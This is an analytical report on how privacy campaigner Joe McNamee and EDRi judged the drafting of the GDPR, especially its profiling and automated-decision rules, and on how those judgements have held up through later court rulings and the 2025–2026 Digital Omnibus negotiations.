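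| Version | What the article covers | Degree of automation | Right to object to the profile itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2012 | "a measure" with legal or significant effects | "solely" automated | Not in this article |
| Parliament, 2014 | All "profiling", with stricter rules if it leads to measures with legal or similar effects | "solely or predominantly" automated | "right to object to profiling" |
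| Council, 2015 | "a decision" with legal or significant effects | "solely" automated | Not in this article |
| Final law, 2016 | "a decision" with legal effects or that "similarly significantly affects" the person | "solely" automated | Not in this article |

All four versions allowed exceptions for contracts, for laws that authorise the practice, and for consent.

Naranjo and McNamee wrote that the article was weak in the Commission's proposal, that the Parliament diluted it, and that the Council "eviscerated" it. The claim about the Parliament seems only partly right. The Parliament added the right to object, widened "solely" to "solely or predominantly", and banned profiling with discriminatory effects. It also required a human assessment of serious cases, with an explanation of the result. But it weakened the article for pseudonymous data, which had angered McNamee in 2013.

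"Eviscerated" is fair if the comparison is with the Parliament's version. The Council's text differed less from the Commission's proposal, since both used "solely". Its main change to the proposal was to replace "measure" with "decision", the word in the 1995 Directive. "Measure" is arguably broader, because it might cover showing someone a higher price.

The Czech government suggested adding the word "similarly" in the Council, and the Commission objected that it would lower the standard of protection. The Council left it out of the June 2015 draft, but the Parliament had used it too, and it is in the final law.

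To see what the wording could mean in practice, suppose an insurer uses software to score 100,000 applicants and the software is wrong for 5% of them. If every error leads to a refusal, the insurer wrongly turns away 5,000 people. These figures are illustrative, though EDRi's briefings mentioned similar error rates.

If the software refuses them with no human involved, all four versions apply. Under the final law, the insurer may still do this if automation is necessary for entering into the contract, but if applicants ask, it must provide human intervention and let them give their views and contest the decision. If 500 people contest their refusals and all of them win, 4,500 wrongful refusals remain. The Parliament's version would have required a human assessment in every case, although some reviewers would presumably have repeated the software's mistakes.

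Now suppose a clerk looks at each score and clicks "confirm". At 30 seconds per applicant, this takes about 833 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. The insurer turns away the same 5,000 people, but it can argue that the decisions are no longer "solely" automated. If that argument succeeds, the applicants lose their rights under Article 22. The Parliament's wording, "predominantly", would have made the argument very difficult, because the score still determines almost everything.

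The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as happening "without human intervention". It doesn't specify how much the clerk must do for her involvement to count. A court could decide that a click without any real review is not intervention, so McNamee's second gap depends partly on interpretation.

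The first gap he identified appears if the insurer refuses nobody and keeps the scores for later. It then holds 100,000 profiles, 5,000 of them wrong, but may not have made any decision. The Parliament's version would have let people object to the scoring. Article 21 of the final law partly fills this gap, because its general right to object expressly mentions profiling. People can stop profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason. For other profiling based on legitimate interest, the usual test weighs their personal grounds against the company's compelling ones.

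### "Open season"

When LIBE voted on 21 October 2013, McNamee said in EDRi's press release *Data protection vote* (2013) that the result would launch an "open season" for online companies to collect data quietly, build profiles and "sell our personalities to the highest bidder". He objected mainly to the committee's treatment of pseudonymous data.

LIBE had put two presumptions in the preamble: that people should reasonably expect companies to use their pseudonymous data, and that profiling based solely on such data did not significantly affect them. The first would have helped an advertising network that knows a reader only as number 48213 to claim a legitimate interest, so it would not need her consent. The second would have exempted its profiling from the stricter rules on measures with significant effects.

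EDRi rightly objected in its briefings that tracking companies care about a person's characteristics rather than her identity. A profile labelled with a code instead of a name can still determine which offers she sees and at what price.

McNamee was right that LIBE had largely replaced consent with an opt-out for this kind of profiling, but "open season" was an exaggeration. Neither presumption would have applied where the facts contradicted it, and data would have stopped counting as pseudonymous once a profile allowed the company to attribute them to a specific person. The network would also have had to tell readers about their right to object "in a highly visible manner", so it could hardly have profiled them secretly. EDRi's press release exaggerated too, by describing the presumption as if it covered corporate profiling in general. The final law contains neither presumption.

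### The case for profiling

The European Banking Federation argued that laws against money laundering sometimes require banks to profile customers. It added that profiling makes sense before a bank approves a mortgage and can benefit the customer. Owe Langfeldt, an EDRi intern, replied in the group's newsletter, EDRi-gram (*European domain names under siege*, 2012), that the Commission's proposal already allowed all of this. The exception for legal authorisation covered profiling to prevent money laundering, the contract exception covered mortgages, and customers would readily consent to profiling that helped them.

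Langfeldt's reply works well for mortgages but less well for money laundering, because the exception required a law that expressly authorised the practice and contained suitable safeguards. A law might order a bank to watch for suspicious payments without mentioning profiling. EDRi's own position also shifted. One of its 2013 briefings first listed consent among several conditions for profiling, but ended with the claim that profiling "can only be done with consent", which, taken literally, would let a money launderer refuse to be profiled.

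Publishers worried instead that consent rules would favour large platforms. A platform whose users log in can ask for consent once and rely on the answer across many services, while a newspaper has to ask visitors who may never return. EDRi's demands only partly addressed this. A ban on tying would probably have hurt the platforms most, since they could no longer have required users to accept unnecessary tracking to get an account. But platforms would still have found it easier to ask for consent, and limits on legitimate interest would have removed newspapers' main alternative.

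Germany and Spain pointed out in the Council that automated processing can also protect people, for example by keeping certain advertisements away from children. A broad rule against profiling without consent might have prohibited this too, unless lawmakers had added an exception.

The Council of the European Union also wrote in its draft preamble that data protection is "not an absolute right" and must be balanced against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. EDRi could accept this principle and still object to letting the company do the balancing. That objection is strong against legitimate interest, where the company judges its own case, but weaker as a defence of a general consent requirement for profiling. Such a rule would settle the balance in advance, even where the profiling does little harm and the business has a good reason for it.

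## How did he judge the final regulation, and how has that judgement held up?

McNamee judged three versions of the reform in 2015. In March, after a Council draft leaked, he said the regulation was "becoming an empty shell". In June he called the Council's agreed position "a brazen effort to destroy" Europe's approach to privacy. In December he said the trilogue deal appeared to have saved the essentials of data protection, but that little of the original ambition was left.

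### The alarms of March and June

EDRi and three other groups published the leaked 350-page draft. McNamee said governments were undermining "almost every single comma and full stop" of the proposal, according to ITPro's *EU data protection reform draft "an empty shell"*. The draft suggested that a company could treat someone's browser settings, such as accepting cookies, as consent to tracking. ITPro also reported that governments did not want information from cookies and similar identifiers to count as personal data.

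When the Council agreed its position in June, McNamee accused it of "pandering to special interests", and he and Privacy International said the text contained 48 exceptions that let governments make their own rules. ITPro's *Privacy groups attack latest EU data protection proposals* also quotes Věra Jourová, the EU justice commissioner, who defended the agreement as "a big step forward". She said that high standards would strengthen consumers' trust and that businesses would gain from a single set of rules in 28 countries. She correctly expected a final deal by the end of the year.

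Jourová's statement did not address the campaigners' specific complaints, and the 48 exceptions called her "single set of rules" directly into question. The Commission had also recorded reservations about several of the Council's changes. She may have praised the text partly because the trilogue could not begin until the governments had agreed on a position.

### What changed by December

The negotiators fixed some of the June text. They dropped the clause that let companies reuse data for incompatible purposes, and they replaced "not excessive" with a requirement that data be necessary. Privacy International's *New EU data protection laws* noted that the final definition of personal data clearly covers IP addresses and location data. The campaigners had objected in June that organisations could no longer bring complaints on people's behalf. The final law allows this, although some collective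 actions depend on national law. The maximum fine rose from the proposed 2% of worldwide turnover to 4%.

Other parts hardly changed. The final regulation did not restore explicit consent for ordinary data, kept legitimate interest broad, and left the article on automated decisions close to the Council's version. Even the idea about browser settings partly survived, because the preamble lists "choosing technical settings" among the ways a person can consent.

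In his EDRi article of 16 December, McNamee wrote that the package was less clear and less protective than it should have been, but "vastly better than it could have been". That is fair for purpose limitation and enforcement but generous for profiling, where the Council got most of what it wanted. The comparison also sets a low standard, because the Parliament had entered the trilogue with a stronger text and almost any compromise would have improved on the Council's.

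### Was the alarm a forecast?

McNamee's statements in March and June described drafts. He did not predict that the final law would look like them, so the better outcome does not prove him wrong.

They were almost certainly also a way to apply pressure. He spoke in March, while governments were still negotiating, and in June, about a week before the trilogue opened. His own manual told campaigners to act before the negotiators reached a compromise. But he seems to have meant what he said, because in December, when the wording was settled, he still described the positions of the Council and some parliamentary committees as "potentially disastrous".

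"Destroy" was still too strong, because under the Council's text companies would still have needed a legal ground to use data, and people could have objected to some uses. It is also hard to say whether the alarm helped. Campaigners drew attention to the worst clauses, but the Parliament and the Commission had their own reasons to resist them.

### The three aims

McNamee first commented on the deal before anyone outside the negotiations had the text, warning in EDRi's statement that "the devil is in the detail". A day later, after LIBE's vote, EDRi and five other groups assessed the result against the reform's three aims.

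They said the law had only partly modernised the rules, and objected that it did not deal thoroughly with profiling, that it used two standards of consent, and that legitimate interest remained a "foggy notion". In his own article, McNamee gave more credit to what was new. Companies now had to report data breaches and consider data protection when designing a product. The law also explained in more detail when people could have their data deleted. He disliked the popular name for this, the "right to be forgotten", because nobody can use it to erase their whole online history or make a newspaper change its archive.

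The third aim was to keep existing levels of protection. Privacy International thought the new rules were no weaker than the old ones, which supports McNamee's view that the essentials had survived. The main qualification is the article that lets governments restrict people's rights by law (Article 21 in the proposal, Article 23 in the final version). The joint statement complained that it now covered more rights. If a government used this power widely, its citizens could have less protection than before.

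The groups were harshest about harmonisation, which they called "a parody of its original intentions".

### Counting the exceptions

In their joint statement, published by EDRi, the groups supported this by saying that the final law had "more permissible exceptions than the previous legislation had articles". The 1995 Directive it replaced had 34. McNamee had said the same of the Council's text in June, when the groups put the number of exceptions at 48.

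In July 2016, however, EDRi's *PROCEED WITH CAUTION* (2016) said there were "almost as many" provisions that countries could implement differently as the Directive had articles, which means slightly fewer than 34. The two claims conflict if they count the same thing, but they may not, since one provision can contain several exceptions. The later figure is probably more reliable because it rests on a detailed review of the adopted law, with an initial analysis by Chris Pounder and an extensive assessment by Douwe Korff, while the groups issued the December claim two days after the deal.

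Neither number shows that the GDPR harmonised less than the Directive. Every country had to write its own law to implement the Directive, so national differences could arise under any of its articles. A fairer test would compare the choices each law left to governments. EDRi's description of the GDPR as "a sort of hybrid between a Regulation and a Directive" is more useful than the count.

The exceptions also vary greatly in importance. EDRi's shorter analysis picked out the ones it considered most dangerous, including these:

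- **Automated decisions.** Under Article 22(2)(b), a national law can authorise decisions made entirely by software, provided it contains suitable safeguards. EDRi warned that this allowed "completely secret automated profiling". That overstates it, because people normally have a right to be told about such decisions, so a government would also need an exception to that right.
- **Restrictions on rights.** Governments can use Article 23 to exempt companies as well as public bodies. A bank's fraud checks, for example, could escape some of the usual rules.
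- **Health and research data.** Countries can set their own rules for using sensitive data in healthcare and research. EDRi feared that commercial projects would pass as research, and that companies would move to the most lenient country.

Governments can also use some of these powers to protect people more. Article 9(4), for example, lets them add conditions on the use of genetic and health data. EDRi accepted that some of the flexibilities were harmless and urged governments to choose the most privacy-friendly reading of the rest.

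### Other verdicts on the deal

Privacy International called the law "ok, but a tremendous missed opportunity". It welcomed the higher fines and the new right to object to profiling for direct marketing, but it feared that national exceptions would leave Europe with "28 laws once again". It also thought some articles were so convoluted that corporate lawyers would earn a living from them for years. Its verdict closely matches McNamee's, but it had also signed the joint statement, so it is not independent support.

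Companies were unhappy for other reasons. The Industry Coalition for Data Protection, whose members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and IBM, warned that investors would look outside Europe, according to *EU data protection reform may promise more than it delivers*, a December 2015 Reuters story in EU Reporter. Businesses had looked forward to the "one-stop shop", under which a company would deal only with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters. Governments weakened this by letting other regulators object to that regulator's decisions.

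McNamee had reason to welcome this change. In 2013 he told DW that enforcement was "notoriously weak in Ireland", where many American technology companies had registered. A pure one-stop shop would have given the Irish regulator the final word on those companies. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also thought it would be a victory if people could easily complain to their own national regulator. But Johannes Caspar, who headed Hamburg's data protection authority, predicted a "hyper bureaucratic procedure" that would slow enforcement.

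Lawyers who advised companies also worried that countries would interpret the law differently. Their concern is better evidence for the complaint about harmonisation than EDRi's count, because they had no interest in making the campaigners look right. Jourová nevertheless repeated the Commission's estimate of what a single law would save businesses, which dated from 2012, before governments added their exceptions.

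### His view in 2018

When McNamee spoke to Baker shortly before leaving EDRi, the GDPR had applied for only a few months. He said it was "progressing in a reasonably good way" and saw no particular problems ahead as long as people did not overreact to odd uses of the law. It was too early to judge enforcement, because regulators had barely begun to use their new powers and the courts had not yet settled what the main terms meant.

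He expected the next big dispute to be about "extrapolated data", meaning information that a company infers about someone rather than collects from them. He thought such data would matter more as organisations used artificial intelligence to make decisions. Baker asked whether the law would need a new category for it. "If the GDPR does what it's supposed to do, possibly not", he replied. This answer is more optimistic than his 2015 article, which found large gaps in the rules on profiling.

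McNamee also complained of "ethics lobbying", by which he meant companies promoting a philosophical debate about ethics "as an alternative to having actual protection for real people". A company that adopts ethical principles can usually interpret them itself, whereas someone with a legal right can take the company to court. But he named no company or document, so the interview is evidence of his suspicion but not of a coordinated campaign. A debate about ethics can also lead to new laws.

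### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on two of the weaknesses he and Naranjo described in 2015. The first was the word "solely" in the article on automated decisions. The court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

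The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise neither firm would have to explain the result, because the agency would not be treated as having decided anything and the bank, which made the decision, usually did not know how the score worked.

This narrows the gap considerably. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, the agency can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that the bank's staff make the decision. But if the bank treats the score as one factor among several and often departs from it, the agency may still fall outside the article. The ruling also doesn't help someone whose profile nobody has used yet, the other gap Naranjo and McNamee described.

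The second ruling concerned trade secrets, which the two men feared companies would cite when people asked to see their data. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025 (case C-203/22), the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for instance, might help.

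If the agency claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' rights. The agency therefore no longer decides for itself what to withhold, although the customer may never see the protected details.

Together, the rulings make the December 2015 complaint about profiling look somewhat too pessimistic, because the judges read the weak wording broadly. But the SCHUFA ruling came more than five years after the law began to apply.

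### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Parliament approved the part amending the AI Act in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and that part is already in force. The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

The Commission proposed loosening Article 22 to let companies rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. A lender with plenty of staff would then have found it much easier to leave all its loan decisions to software.

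The Council's first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026, removed this change (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, more than 20 groups asked the Council not to revive the provisions it had deleted (EPIC, *Council of the EU Must Prevent GDPR Changes From Eroding Privacy Rights*, 2026). The Council agreed its final position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no change to Article 22.

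The old dispute over pseudonymous data also returned. The Commission proposed that the same records could be personal data for one company and not for another, depending on whether each could identify the people in them. An advertising firm that knew a shopper only as customer 48213 might then have treated her purchases as outside the law, but the supermarket that held her name could not have. EDRi argued that such records pass through many organisations, and that one of them can often identify the person. The governments kept the existing definition.

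The Council's position is less protective on legitimate interest. It includes a new article on using personal data for AI, and the sources disagree about how far the article goes. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, says in *AI* that an AI company's interest would automatically be assumed to outweigh people's rights. Rudl (2026) gives a milder account in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, saying that companies would still rely on the GDPR's ordinary rule on legitimate interest and people could object. In March, EDRi had warned in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) only of a risk that the new rule would create a presumption in companies' favour.

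The two October accounts also differ on Germany. noyb says Germany supported the change, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both could be right if Germany accepted the AI article but objected to other parts of the package.

Either way, the dispute supports the joint statement's criticism of legitimate interest. The negotiators left the term vague in 2015, and governments now want to use it for a purpose that hardly anyone was discussing then. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, said the changes would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation while "maintaining established policy goals". noyb replies that the largest American companies would gain most, because they already hold the most data. McNamee made a similar argument in 2018, when he said weak data protection favours the biggest companies.

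The trilogue can't start until the Parliament has a position. Its negotiators presented a first draft report in July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), and Rudl reported in October that the Parliament expected to agree its position in February. That date now looks doubtful. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks had paused because of a split within the EPP, the Parliament's largest political group.

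### The fifteen-year warning

In October 2013 McNamee told DW that if politicians watered the principles down, the reform would be "the last reform for at least 15 years". The Commission proposed amending the law twelve years later, so he will have been wrong about the date if the EU adopts the changes before October 2028. But he was warning that privacy campaigners would not get another chance to strengthen the rules. The proposal gives them little chance of that, and they have spent most of 2026 trying to keep what they won in 2015.
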